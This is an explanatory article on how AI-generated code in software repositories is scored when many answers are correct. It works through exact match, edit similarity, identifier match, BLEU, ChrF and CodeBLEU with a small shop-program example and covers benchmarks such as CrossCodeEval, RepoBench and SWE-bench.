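# Scoring AI-written code in whole repositories when many answers are correct

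## Four repository tasks and why each has many correct answers

Language models write, extend and repair code inside software repositories, and they describe that code in prose. A repository is the full set of files, tests and history that make up one software project. Researchers measure how well a model does this work with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method for scoring each output. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 291 benchmarks released before June 2025. Many of the tasks come from the history of real projects and include a reference solution, which is the code or text that a human developer wrote at the time. Other solutions may also be correct, so benchmarks need a way to score correct outputs that differ from the reference.

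### The four tasks

In code completion, a model continues an unfinished file from the developer's cursor, and may write the rest of a line or a whole block. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to improve such completions, describes a case where the correct line is `get_by_id(order1.id)`, which looks something up by the identifier of an object called `order1`. The model's most frequent guess was `get_by_id(1)`, which is valid code with the wrong argument. The lines after the cursor mention `order1.id`, which is a clue to the correct argument.

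Writing a new function or feature leaves more for the model to decide. In one example from *DevBench*, a completion benchmark from Microsoft (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), the model must add a `resume` method to a `Subscription` class that has a set of states, an audit log and a cooldown period. The method has to check that the subscription is paused and the cooldown has elapsed, then change the state through an existing helper, `_transition`, which keeps the audit log consistent. A method that set the new state directly would look reasonable but leave a gap in the log. This example fits on a page, but features in working projects are much larger. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build up one feature over several stages, the median reference change is 426 lines of source code per stage, and the changes touch 7.71 source files on average.

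In a repair task, the model receives a bug report (an "issue") from the project's public tracker, along with the repository as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the files. SWE-bench, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, takes its issues from open-source Python projects. SWE-bench-Live is a separate benchmark with the same kind of task, and its makers keep adding newer issues. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses one SWE-bench-Live issue, number 9682 in the xarray library. Four models and the human developer wrote five different patches for it, using two strategies, and all five passed the tests. In a similar task, fixing a broken build, the automatic checks that a project runs on its changes (continuous integration, or CI) have failed, and the model must read the logs and get the checks to pass again.

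In the last task, the model writes documentation rather than code. *Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024), a suite of benchmarks from JetBrains Research, gives a model the source code of a module and one sentence on what the documentation should contain. The model then writes the document, for example a quick-start guide. The human-written documents average 2,549 tokens (words or pieces of words), so "summary" here means several pages rather than a sentence above a function.

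### What the rest of the repository demands

A function written as a stand-alone exercise is correct if it computes the right result. Inside a repository, it must also call other functions by their existing names, return values the calling files can use, and follow the project's conventions. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) defines the repository-level problem by its dependencies across files, changing context and system-level constraints.

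Code completion can depend heavily on other files in the repository. Wang and colleagues tested a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, on 2,124 Python lines from the CrossCodeEval benchmark, chosen because they need information from elsewhere in the project. The model reproduced the developer's line in 6.12% of cases when it saw only the current file, and in 33.47% when it also saw passages retrieved from other files. Dependencies between files also cause failures when models write more code. In *RepoGenesis* (2026), where models generate an entire web service from a written description, inconsistency between files accounted for 139 of 277 failures.

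Projects enforce their conventions. Of the 77 broken builds that Bogomolov and colleagues collected, 35 had failed only because of formatting. The newer *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) grades a repair by re-running the project's whole workflow, including the formatting and configuration checks, so a patch that fixes the bug but violates the project's formatting rules fails.

A correct answer may also have to change several files, although the older benchmarks seldom required it. The median reference edit in SWE-bench is about 15 lines in one file, according to *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026). *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) reports that 14.2% of reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue subset, change two or more files, compared with 85.6% in the later SWE-bench Pro. Changes made in practice fall somewhere between. *AgentPack*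 (2025), a collection of changes that people made together with coding agents, has medians of two to three files and 67 to 102 lines, depending on the agent.

### From a handful of answers to no limit

A repository leaves few correct choices for a single line because it has already fixed names such as `get_by_id` and `order1`, so Wang and colleagues accept the developer's line as a reasonable stand-in for correctness. Their samples partly support this. When they drew ten completions per task from small code models, at least eight of the ten agreed on roughly a quarter to a third of the tasks, all of which were single lines or single library calls.

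For function bodies, by contrast, 96% of the ten-sample pools across 455 tasks contained no repeated candidate. The samples came from one small model and many were surely wrong, so this figure measures how much the outputs vary and is weak evidence of how many correct bodies exist. A simple calculation better shows how many there can be. If a function has ten statements and each can be written in two acceptable ways, independently of the others, there are already 1,024 correct bodies, before counting versions that rename a variable or move a step into a helper.

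Peng and colleagues counted distinct repairs for 339 issues from SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live, which they gave to Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. They removed comments and formatting from the patches that passed the tests, and treated two patches as the same solution if the resulting files were identical. With the developer's patch included, 77.29% of the issues had at least two distinct solutions and 11.21% had five. The true variety is probably greater, because five sources could give at most five solutions and an issue that no model solved counted as having one. However, the method also treats two patches as different when one only moves the same logic elsewhere, which inflates the figures somewhat.

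Claude Opus 5's patch matched the developer's for 48% of the issues it solved on SWE-bench and 26% of those it solved on SWE-bench-Live. A grader that accepted only the developer's patch would have rejected the rest of its solutions.

Correct repairs vary more in their wording than in their location. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 350 SWE-bench issues that two or more models had solved, and in 99.4% of them the sets of edited files overlapped. In one of the exceptions, an agent edited `contenttypes/fields.py` where the developer had changed `fields/__init__.py`, and the tests still passed. A new feature allows more variation than a repair, because its specification describes behaviour and the author decides how to divide the work among files.

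There is practically no limit to the number of correct ways to document a repository. *CodeWiki* (2025), a study of generated documentation, notes that descriptions of one repository can differ in structure and style while sharing the same underlying architecture. Asking an expert doesn't settle which description is best. For *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of user-facing documentation, one maintainer per repository wrote the grading criteria. Each maintainer's preferences were defensible, but they changed what the benchmark measured. Experts who later saw machine-generated criteria often agreed with points they had not thought of themselves.

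### Graders and their two kinds of error

A grader turns an output into a score, and graders for code fall into three families. Comparison with a reference measures how closely the output resembles the developer's text. Execution runs the output, usually against the project's tests. Judgement relies on a person or a language model to assess the output. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) uses nearly the same families, but its last group contains only model judges. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead groups string matching and tests together as "code-based" graders, separate from model-based and human ones. That grouping is sensible for an engineer who cares about speed and repeatability, but it suits the problem of many correct answers less well, because string matching checks how code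 is written while tests check what it does, and the two may score the same line of code differently.

Each family of scoring methods has practical drawbacks. In *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of language models as judges, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that comparison needs good references, and that tests need people to write them and set up an environment to run them in. They also cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human judgement is problematic, mainly for reasons of time, expertise and cost. Researchers often choose a metric because of these constraints. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the cost of completion, ran tests on small self-contained problems but used similarity for RepoBench, a repository-level benchmark, because running that code would have required building complete software systems. *RepoCoder* (2023) had made a similar division,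 using unit tests for function bodies, and exact match and edit similarity (a score based on the number of character edits between two strings) for lines and library calls. Kumarappan and colleagues use all three families on the same completions.

A grader makes a false accept when it marks a wrong output as correct, and a false reject when it marks a correct output as wrong. Anthropic's guide describes a false reject from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location, an agent could fail by saving a correct script somewhere else.

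Both terms assume a standard of correctness outside the grader, and people may disagree about that standard. Peng and colleagues found an issue on which three repair strategies all passed the tests, although two of them brought back a heavy dependency that the developer had deliberately removed. Those two are false accepts if "correct" includes serving the developer's evident purpose, but not if it means only that the reported fault is gone.

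One line of code is enough to compare graders on. Suppose that a shop's program must work out what a customer owes for several units of one item:

| Role | Code |
|---|---|
| Reference | `total = price * qty` |
| Correct alternative | `total = qty * price` |
| Wrong answer | `total = price + qty` |

With a price of 5 and a quantity of 3, both correct lines give 15, and the wrong one, which adds them, gives 8. A grader makes a false reject if it rejects the alternative correct line and a false accept if it accepts the sum.

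### One suite, six tasks and no common metric

Long Code Arena, a suite from June 2024, covers several of these tasks. Bogomolov and colleagues drew most of the material from a pool of 4,343 open-source repositories, checked the samples by hand, and then chose metrics for each task separately. The models they tested are long out of date, but their choice of metrics is still instructive.

| Task | Size of the set | Metric |
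|---|---|---|
| Generating a program that uses a given library | 150 programs | ChrF; API Recall |
| Repairing a broken build | 77 builds | Share of builds that pass when re-run |
| Completing a line | 32,803 lines in 934 files | Exact match |
| Writing a commit message (the note that describes a change) | 163 commits | BLEU, ROUGE, ChrF, BERTScore |
| Locating a bug | 150 issues | Recall and precision at k, F1, mean average precision |
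| Summarising a module | 216 documents | CompScore |

ChrF, BLEU and ROUGE count the runs of characters or words that an output shares with the reference, while BERTScore compares the two using learned representations of meaning. API Recall is the share of the reference program's library-specific calls that also appear in the output. The bug-localization metrics come from search engines and give a higher score when a model ranks the right files near the top. CompScore is a judge model's preference between the generated document and the human-written one.

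Averaging these six rows would be meaningless. GPT-4 reached an API Recall of 37% on library-based programs and a mean average precision of 0.39 on bug location, but these are different metrics, so comparing them doesn't show which task it did better on.

For three of the tasks, the metric suits the number of correct answers. Single lines are scored by exact match, builds by execution and documents by a judge. The metrics for whole programs and bug location fit less well. A whole program can be written correctly in a great many ways, yet the suite compares each program with the library authors' example without running it. API Recall rests on the assumption that a good solution uses the same calls as that example, so a program that does the job with other functions from the library loses marks. Bug location has a related weakness, because only the files the developer edited count as correct.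 A model that pointed to `contenttypes/fields.py`, where the agent in *Coherence Collapse* made its successful repair, would get no credit for it.

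## Exact match and edit similarity

Exact match (EM), which Long Code Arena uses for single lines, is 1 if the output is identical to the reference solution and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity (ES) gives partial credit based on how many characters would have to change to turn the output into the reference. Both compare only two strings and take very little computation, and *Green AI* cites a literature review that lists them among the most common metrics for code completion. Studies average them over all tasks and usually multiply the result by 100, so an average ES of 0.61 appears as 61.

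### How edit similarity works

ES rests on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. *RepoCoder* gives the usual formula:

ES = 1 − Lev(output, reference) / max(length of output, length of reference)

Suppose a model writes `net` where the developer wrote `rent`. A program finds the edit distance by filling in a grid with the output's letters down the side and the reference's letters along the top. Each cell holds the distance between the output's letters down to that row and the reference's letters up to that column.

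| | (nothing) | r | e | n | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| n | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| t | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first row and column count letters, since turning nothing into `ren` takes three insertions. Every other cell is the smallest of three sums: the cell above plus 1 (deleting a letter of the output), the cell to the left plus 1 (inserting a letter of the reference), and the cell diagonally up and to the left plus 0 if the two letters match or 1 if they differ (substituting a letter). The bottom right cell is the edit distance, 2. The two edits are replacing `n` with `r` and inserting `n` after `e`. The longer string has four letters, so ES is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

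The line from the shop's program, `total = price * qty`, has 19 characters including spaces. The wrong answer, `total = price + qty`, needs one substitution, so its ES is 1 − 1/19 = 0.95. The correct alternative, `total = qty * price`, needs ten edits: three substitutions and two insertions to turn `qty` into `price`, and three substitutions and two deletions to turn `price` into `qty`. Its ES is 1 − 10/19 = 0.47. EM is 0 for both lines, so it falsely rejects the correct one. ES does worse here, because any threshold low enough to accept the correct line also accepts the wrong one.

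ES also depends on whether edits are counted in characters or tokens. Wang and colleagues count characters in the CARET study, whereas *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes ES as a measure of token-level similarity. If each name and symbol is one token, the reference has five tokens. The wrong line differs in one of them and scores 0.80, while the correct alternative differs in two and scores 0.60. The gap is smaller than when counting characters, but the wrong line still scores higher.

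### Matching only the names, or only the first line

Identifier match compares only the names of variables, functions and other identifiers extracted from the output and the reference. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the F1 score for this comparison in *In Line with Context*. Precision is the share of the output's names that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's names that also occur in the output, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

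This works well when the hard part of a line is finding the right name. In the earlier example from the CARET study, the model's `get_by_id(1)` contains one name and the developer's `get_by_id(order1.id)` contains three, so precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. ES is slightly higher, at 0.60, because the output lacks eight of the developer's 20 characters.

Identifier match has its own exact version, and studies disagree about whether order counts. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CrossCodeEval*, extract ordered lists of identifiers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Call Grep*, follow the same scheme but treat the identifiers as a set. For the shop's program, the choice decides whether the correct alternative gets full marks or none:

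| Output | EM | ES (characters) | ES (tokens) | Identifier EM (ordered) | Identifier EM (set) | Identifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total = qty * price` (correct) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `total = price + qty` (wrong) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the six scores is higher for the correct line than for the wrong one. A metric that compares only identifiers ignores operators, so it gives the same score to a sum and a product of the same variables.

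Another variant compares only part of the output. Wang and colleagues count a completion as an exact match if its first line that isn't a comment equals the developer's line, regardless of what the model writes after it.

### RepoEval, RepoBench and CrossCodeEval

Three benchmarks from 2023 made exact match (EM) and edit similarity (ES) the standard scores for repository-level code completion, and researchers still use all three. The models in the original experiments are long out of date, but the results show how the scores behave.

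RepoEval, the benchmark that *RepoCoder* introduced, has 1,600 single lines and 1,600 calls to functions defined in the same repository, all in Python. EM and ES score these. RepoEval also has 373 function bodies of 3 to 30 lines, which are scored with unit tests and come from a separate group of small repositories that are easy to set up. The single lines are a random sample, and some are poor tests. Lu and colleagues found six targets that consist of an opening brace and its indentation, so a model could get full marks on them by writing `{`. They built an alternative, StmtEval, from 999 complete statements.

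RepoBench, by Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023), tests how well models predict the next line of a Python or Java file in three settings. The line may use something from another file for the first time, use something from another file that has already appeared in the current one, or need no other file. On the Python tasks with shorter prompts, CodeGen 16B had the best exact match score (33.41, against 31.31 for OpenAI's Codex), and Codex had the best edit similarity (72.22, against 71.22). Liu and colleagues called the leading models almost indistinguishable in Python, which is sensible given such small margins.

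CrossCodeEval has 9,928 tasks from 1,002 repositories in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. Ding and colleagues wanted lines that a model could complete only with information from other files. To find them, they replaced each class imported from the same project with an empty one and ran a code checker, which reported every name that the empty class no longer supplied. The model starts at a random point before one of these names on the same line and must finish the statement, which has 3 to 30 tokens. They also discarded tasks whose answer appeared word for word in another file, and tasks that a small model could already complete exactly from the current file.

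Even so, ES was high for models given only the current file. On the Python tasks, StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter open model, had an EM of 8.82 and an ES of 61.08. Ordinary syntax and guessable names evidently account for more than half of the available similarity, so an ES of 60 on this benchmark should be considered poor. When the model was also given passages retrieved from other files, EM rose nearly 80%, to 15.72, while ES rose less than 10%, to 66.28.

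The rise in EM also hides changes in which lines matched. StarCoder matched 235 Python lines without retrieval. When retrieval was added, it lost 192 of those matches and gained 376 others. Ding and colleagues attribute such changes largely to the quality of the retrieved passages, but EM alone cannot show how many of the 192 lines became wrong rather than different but still correct.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. On the TypeScript tasks, retrieval raised StarCoder's EM from 6.35 to 8.31 but lowered its ES from 51.22 to 44.87. In *M2rc-Eval* (2024), a benchmark covering many programming languages, retrieval raised Code Llama-7B's EM on C# from 19.6 to 22.9 but lowered its ES from 52.6 to 48.9. EM counts only lines that match the reference exactly, whereas ES also depends on how close the other lines come. Retrieved passages may help a model complete more lines exactly while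 making its other lines less similar to the reference.

A paper that reports only one kind of score can therefore give a partial picture. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports CrossCodeEval results as ES and identifier F1, the two scores that give partial credit. CrossCodeEval results from different papers may also cover different tasks. In *STALL+* (2024), for example, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed invalid items and kept 2,460 of the 2,665 Python tasks.

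*Better Call Grep*, a recent example of research using CrossCodeEval, reports EM, ES, recall and F1, each for the whole code and for identifiers alone. It also compares its retrieval method with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with both running on DeepSeek-V3.2. On a sample of 446 Python tasks, F1 over code tokens was 76.55 for the agent and 89.10 for the retrieval method. The agent may well be worse at this narrow job, but the scores measure similarity to the developer's line, so an unknown part of the gap could come from differences in wording rather than correctness.

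### Where the answer ends

A grader has to decide which part of the output is the answer before comparing anything. Suppose the correct line is `total = price * qty`, and a model writes it but continues with `print(total)` on the next line. The output then has 32 characters, and 13 of them are extra, counting the line break. If the grader compares the whole output, EM drops from 1 to 0 and ES drops from 1 to 0.59, far below the 0.95 for the incorrect line `total = price + qty`.

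Benchmarks deal with this by cutting the output short. CrossCodeEval lets a model generate up to 50 tokens. For Python, it then adds these tokens to the prompt one at a time until the code parses (obeys the language's grammar) and the next token is a new line. For the other three languages, it cuts the output at the first semicolon or brace. Lu and colleagues instead stop the model during generation, at the end of the line for RepoEval's line tasks and at the end of a valid statement elsewhere.

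It is debatable whether such cuts are fair. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024) examined four benchmarks for infilling, in which the model fills a gap between existing pieces of code. Each benchmark had a truncation rule suited to its kind of gap, and existing models scored significantly lower without these rules. The paper argues that truncation hides models' failure to plan a completion that joins up with the code after the gap. Training can partly correct this. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models that did better without truncation, especially when the gap consisted of complete lines, though gaps that began and ended at random points still required it. Cutting at the end of a line seems harmless, since a code editor could do the same, but a rule that relies on knowing what kind of text is missing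 gives the model help it would not have in use.

Models without instruction training are particularly likely to keep generating text after the completion should end. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of completion in the programming language Pharo, most of these models' solutions contained extra code or control tokens after the intended completion, which lowered their similarity scores. The paper describes cleaning up the output as error-prone, specific to each model and too slow for live completion.

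Chat models cause a different problem because they surround code with explanations and code-block markers. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024) first extracts the code with pattern-matching rules. For tasks that ask for a block of code, it then deletes lines from the end until the remainder forms a complete block and fits the structure of the surrounding file. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) found that 33.10% of one model's outputs parsed when it took the last code block of each reply, and 33.12% when it accepted a reply if any block parsed. Without extraction, only 0.04% parsed. Skipping extraction would also lower EM, because the markers alone are enough to make two strings differ.

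Spacing causes a similar but smaller problem. Python runs `total=price*qty` the same way as the reference, but without normalisation the compact version has an EM of 0 and an ES of 0.79. However, a Python grader cannot delete all white space, because indentation determines which statements belong to a loop or a condition.

### What length does to the two scores

A longer output has more places to differ from the reference. If each token independently had a 95% chance of matching the developer's, a 15-token line would match completely in 46% of cases, a 35-token call in 17% and a 100-token function in 0.6%. The first two lengths are the averages Lu and colleagues measured for RepoEval's lines and calls. Real scores fall more slowly because getting one token right makes the following ones easier to get right. With RepoCoder's retrieval, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 57.00% of the lines and 49.44% of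 the calls.

EM is very low for whole functions. Hu and colleagues tested recent models on function bodies from two Python benchmarks. On DevEval's 1,825 functions, their method with DeepSeek-V3 reached an EM of 11.56 and an ES of 70.50. On RepoExec's 355 functions, the same combination reached an EM of 2.22 and an ES of 62.01. GPT-5-mini did not exactly match any RepoExec function under any of the six methods they compared, so EM could not rank the methods, although their ES ranged from 24.47 to 49.27.

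The same study scored the final return lines of the DevEval functions separately. EM was 37.92, more than three times the figure for whole functions, but ES was 62.51, eight points lower than for whole functions. Return lines therefore appear much easier to get right than whole functions when measured by EM, but harder when measured by ES. ES is probably higher for whole functions because a long function contains many predictable characters, such as indentation, keywords and repeated names, which raise the score whether or not the logic is right.

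A longer version of the shop's program makes the effect visible:

```python
def order_total(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price * item.qty
    return total
```

This function has 116 characters. If a model writes `+` in place of `*`, every order comes out wrong, and ES is 0.99. The same mistake in the single line gave 0.95, so the extra boilerplate has made the error look smaller. A developer might also write the function in two lines:

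```python
def order_total(items):
    return sum(item.price * item.qty for item in items)
```

This version is correct and has 79 characters. Turning it into the longer one takes at least 37 insertions, so its ES cannot exceed 0.68.

ES can also be high for code that cannot run. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* analysed 36,051 outputs from one model, all of which failed to parse, and in 98.6% of them the fault was an extra closing bracket. The median failing output had 298 characters, and an output of that length would have an ES of 0.997 if the bracket were the only difference from the reference.

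Length can also make the two scores rank methods differently. With Qwen3-Coder on DevEval, the retrieval method GraphCoder had an EM of 0.00 and an ES of 59.85, while RepoCoder had an EM of 2.90 and an ES of 45.00. Neither score shows which method produced more working functions.

### The case for keeping string metrics

*Green AI*, published in 2026, scores its repository tasks with string metrics, though it acknowledges that they may look too strict because working code can use different names. It gives three reasons for this choice, which hold for different kinds of output.

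One reason to use exact match and edit similarity is that they don't require building every project. This is a strong argument when the tasks are single lines from many repositories. CrossCodeEval has about ten tasks per repository, so a grader that ran the code would have to build a thousand projects to check about ten lines in each. Even then, a project's tests might never run the line in question.

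The argument is weaker for function bodies, because a benchmark can draw these longer tasks from fewer projects, as RepoEval does with its small repositories. Hu and colleagues object that test results are unstable. In their experiments, scores fluctuated considerably between runs, and outputs often failed because of subtle environment problems unrelated to the model. That is a good reason to repair the environment or repeat the runs. String scores avoid the fluctuation, but EM scores on RepoExec fall between 0 and 3, so there is almost nothing to compare, and ES has the faults just described.

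*Green AI* also argues that the repository determines most names. A model that can see the project's files ought to use the project's own names, so it is fair to compare its output with the developer's text. RepoBench offers some support. Codex matched 26.67% of the Python lines that were the first in their file to use something from another file, and 39.40% of the lines where the same thing had already appeared in the current file. In a short call such as `get_by_id(order1.id)`, nearly every token is a name that already exists, so a string that differs from the developer's is probably wrong.

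However, code can use the developer's names and still differ from the developer's text. On DevEval, the method of Hu and colleagues reached an identifier F1 of 78.01 with DeepSeek-V3, so its functions mostly used the developer's names, but only 11.56% of them matched the developer's text. On RepoExec, the identifier F1 was 72.84 and 2.22% of functions matched. The argument for EM also fails for single lines where order is free, as in `qty * price`, or where the developer is inventing a name or wording a message. It therefore supports EM for lines and calls that mainly reuse existing names, but gives little support for using it on anything as long as a function.

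The remaining reason is that nearly right code saves typing, because a developer can accept it and fix the errors. In a realistic example that Lu and colleagues give from RepoEval, the developer wrote `self._obs_pool = CachePool('obs', self._env_num)`, and a small model suggested the same line with `'obs_pool'` as the label. The suggestion has an EM of 0 and an ES of 0.91, and correcting it means deleting five characters. Lu and colleagues count it as a failure, because they simulate users by assuming that they accept exact matches and reject everything else. *Green AI* would give it most of the credit. Which treatment is right depends on whether the developer notices the wrong label and how long the correction takes, and comparing the strings measures neither.

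The argument from typing is most plausible for a single line that the developer reads in full before accepting. It is weaker when the mistake is easy to overlook, such as a plus sign in place of a multiplication sign, or when the output is so long that it takes longer to check than to write. ES also compares the output with only one reference text. The line `total = qty * price` needs no correction, but its score implies that a developer would have to change about half of it.

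*Codev-Bench* (2024) compared models' average ES with the share of their completions that passed tests, in four completion scenarios, and concluded that in most cases ES did not objectively reflect quality. Results in *Green AI* also give reason for caution when comparing ES between languages. On RepoBench, the median ES was 56.43 for Java and 43.02 for Python, but pass rates on the study's small self-contained problems did not differ significantly between the two languages. This evidence is weak because the tasks and model versions differed. *Green AI* suggests that Java's stricter and more explicit structure could account for part of its higher ES.

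Edit similarity (ES) also reflects saved typing only if a developer makes the remaining corrections. When an agent writes a patch and runs it without a developer editing each line, a plus sign in the wrong place stays there, so the patch saves nobody any work even if its ES is 0.99.

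## Metrics that compare word sequences, syntax or learned meaning

The line `total = qty * price` in the shop's program is correct and differs from the reference only in the order of its two factors, but edit similarity gives it a low score and exact match gives it zero. Researchers have tried to design more forgiving metrics that still compare code with a reference instead of running it. Some compare short pieces of the code, some compare its structure, and some compare representations learned by a neural network.

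### BLEU and ChrF

BLEU comes from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced it to compare a program's translation with human ones. Researchers later adopted it for code, and for prose about code. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so `total total total` gets one match and not three. The formula is:

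BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + … + w_N log p_N)

N is usually 4 and each weight is 1/4, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty, which keeps a model from scoring well by writing only a few safe tokens. It is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference.

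The shop's lines have only five tokens, so the examples use N = 2. Every token and pair in the fragment `total = price` is also in the reference. But the fragment has only three tokens and the reference has five, so the brevity penalty lowers its score from 1 to e^(1 − 5/3) = 0.51. The swapped line contains all five of the reference's tokens, so p₁ is 1. Only one of its four pairs, `total =`, is in the reference, so p₂ is 0.25 and BLEU is √(1 × 0.25) = 0.50. The wrong line, `total = price + qty`, matches four of five tokens and two of four pairs, so its BLEU is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63.

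BLEU scores therefore stay high when code is reordered in pieces long enough to keep most of their n-grams, such as whole statements. They drop sharply when short pieces are swapped or variables are renamed. A wrong operator or number lowers the score of a long output only slightly, because it changes only the few n-grams that contain it.

ChrF applies a similar idea to runs of one to six characters. It averages precision and recall over the six lengths and combines them into an F-score. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) gives the formula as (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), where β sets how much recall counts. ChrF is more tolerant of similar names than BLEU, which treats `image_path` and `image_paths` as two different tokens. ChrF gives credit for nearly all of their shared characters, which is helpful if the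 name is a harmless variant but harmful if the program contains both names. With spaces ignored, ChrF is 0.53 for the swapped line and 0.74 for the wrong one.

### CodeBLEU adds keywords, syntax and data flow

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that BLEU ignores what distinguishes code from prose: a small set of keywords, a tree structure and a precise meaning. Their metric is a weighted sum of four scores, normally with a weight of 0.25 each:

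CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The weighted BLEU compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. For the syntax match, a parser turns the reference and the output into abstract syntax trees, which show how constructs nest. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves, which hold the names, and compute the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the output. The data-flow match compares graphs of where each variable's value comes from. It renumbers variables by order of appearance, so their names don't matter.

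In one of the paper's examples, the output differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. BLEU is 75.71 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the syntax and data-flow matches are both 100, which raises CodeBLEU to 88.04. (The figure's caption gives 68.14 and 83.97, but the four parts in the text average 88.04.) In another example, a function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax match is 100, so only the data-flow match detects the mistake. Because the data-flow match makes up a quarter of CodeBLEU, even a complete mismatch lowers the score by only 25 points.

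The shop's two lines have the same syntax tree without the leaves, because the operator is also a leaf. In both lines `total` gets its value from `price` and `qty`, so the data flow is also the same. Neither line has a keyword, so the weighted BLEU equals p₁.

| Output | BLEU (N = 2) | ChrF | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total = qty * price` (correct) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| `total = price + qty` (wrong) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

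CodeBLEU is the first metric so far to score the correct line higher, but only by 0.02. The incorrect line still scores 0.86, which is high for code that adds a price to a quantity.

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on code generation, translation and repair. Ten programmers rated a sample of outputs from 1 to 5, and CodeBLEU correlated better with their ratings than BLEU or exact match did. The study did not include ChrF.

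### CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore

*CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises three later metrics, each of which addresses a different weakness. CrystalBLEU deals with inflated scores. Any two Python functions are likely to share sequences such as `for i in range(`, whatever they do, and BLEU counts these as matches. CrystalBLEU ignores n-grams that are common throughout a language, so unrelated functions score lower and the remaining overlap reflects the task. However, a correct solution with different names or a different layout still loses marks, and a single wrong operator still affects only a few n-grams.

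CodeBERTScore is designed not to penalize differences in wording. CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the tokens around it. The metric compares the output's vectors with the reference's. If a model writes `quantity` where the developer wrote `qty`, the two vectors can be close because the names have the same role in the line. But plus and multiplication signs also occur in similar surroundings, so the metric may wrongly treat them as nearly equivalent.

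CodeScore is a model trained on code with known test results to predict how an output would fare if someone ran the tests. In principle, it could accept a correct program of unfamiliar design and reject one with a wrong operator. But it makes this prediction without running the code, and there is less reason to trust it on projects unlike those in its training data. Yang and colleagues class CodeScore as a reference-based metric, but it can also work from a written description of the task.

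### How large a gap has to be

Papers often rank models by small differences in these scores. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) examined whether such differences match programmers' opinions of the code. They tested BLEU, ChrF, CodeBLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and RUBY. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR combines precision and recall, and lowers the score when matching words are scattered. RUBY compares graphs of a program's dependencies, and falls back on syntax trees or edit distance when it can't build them.

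The study used two Python datasets. The CoNaLa test set has 472 requests from the question site Stack Overflow, mostly with one-line answers. The HearthStone test set has 66 classes that describe cards in a game, and nearly all the classes have the same outline. Programmers rated each output from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). On average, each CoNaLa output received about 4.5 ratings and each HearthStone class received four.

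BLEU scores did not reflect the largest improvement in the CoNaLa results. The programmers rated Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, 59.85 out of 100 and the best older model 40.10. Codex scored 33.04 on BLEU and the older model scored 33.14, whereas on ChrF Codex led by 42.84 to 32.67.

Five models form only ten pairs, so Evtikhiev and Sokolov created more models by replacing 1% to 30% of a model's outputs with better-rated or worse-rated ones. This gave them 81 models for CoNaLa and 29 for HearthStone. For every pair, they checked whether the metric's scores matched the programmers' ratings on which model, if either, was significantly better.

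| Metric | Disagreement on CoNaLa | Disagreement on HearthStone |
|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 8.5% | 28.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| METEOR | 14.2% | 42.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 62.5% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 33.6% |

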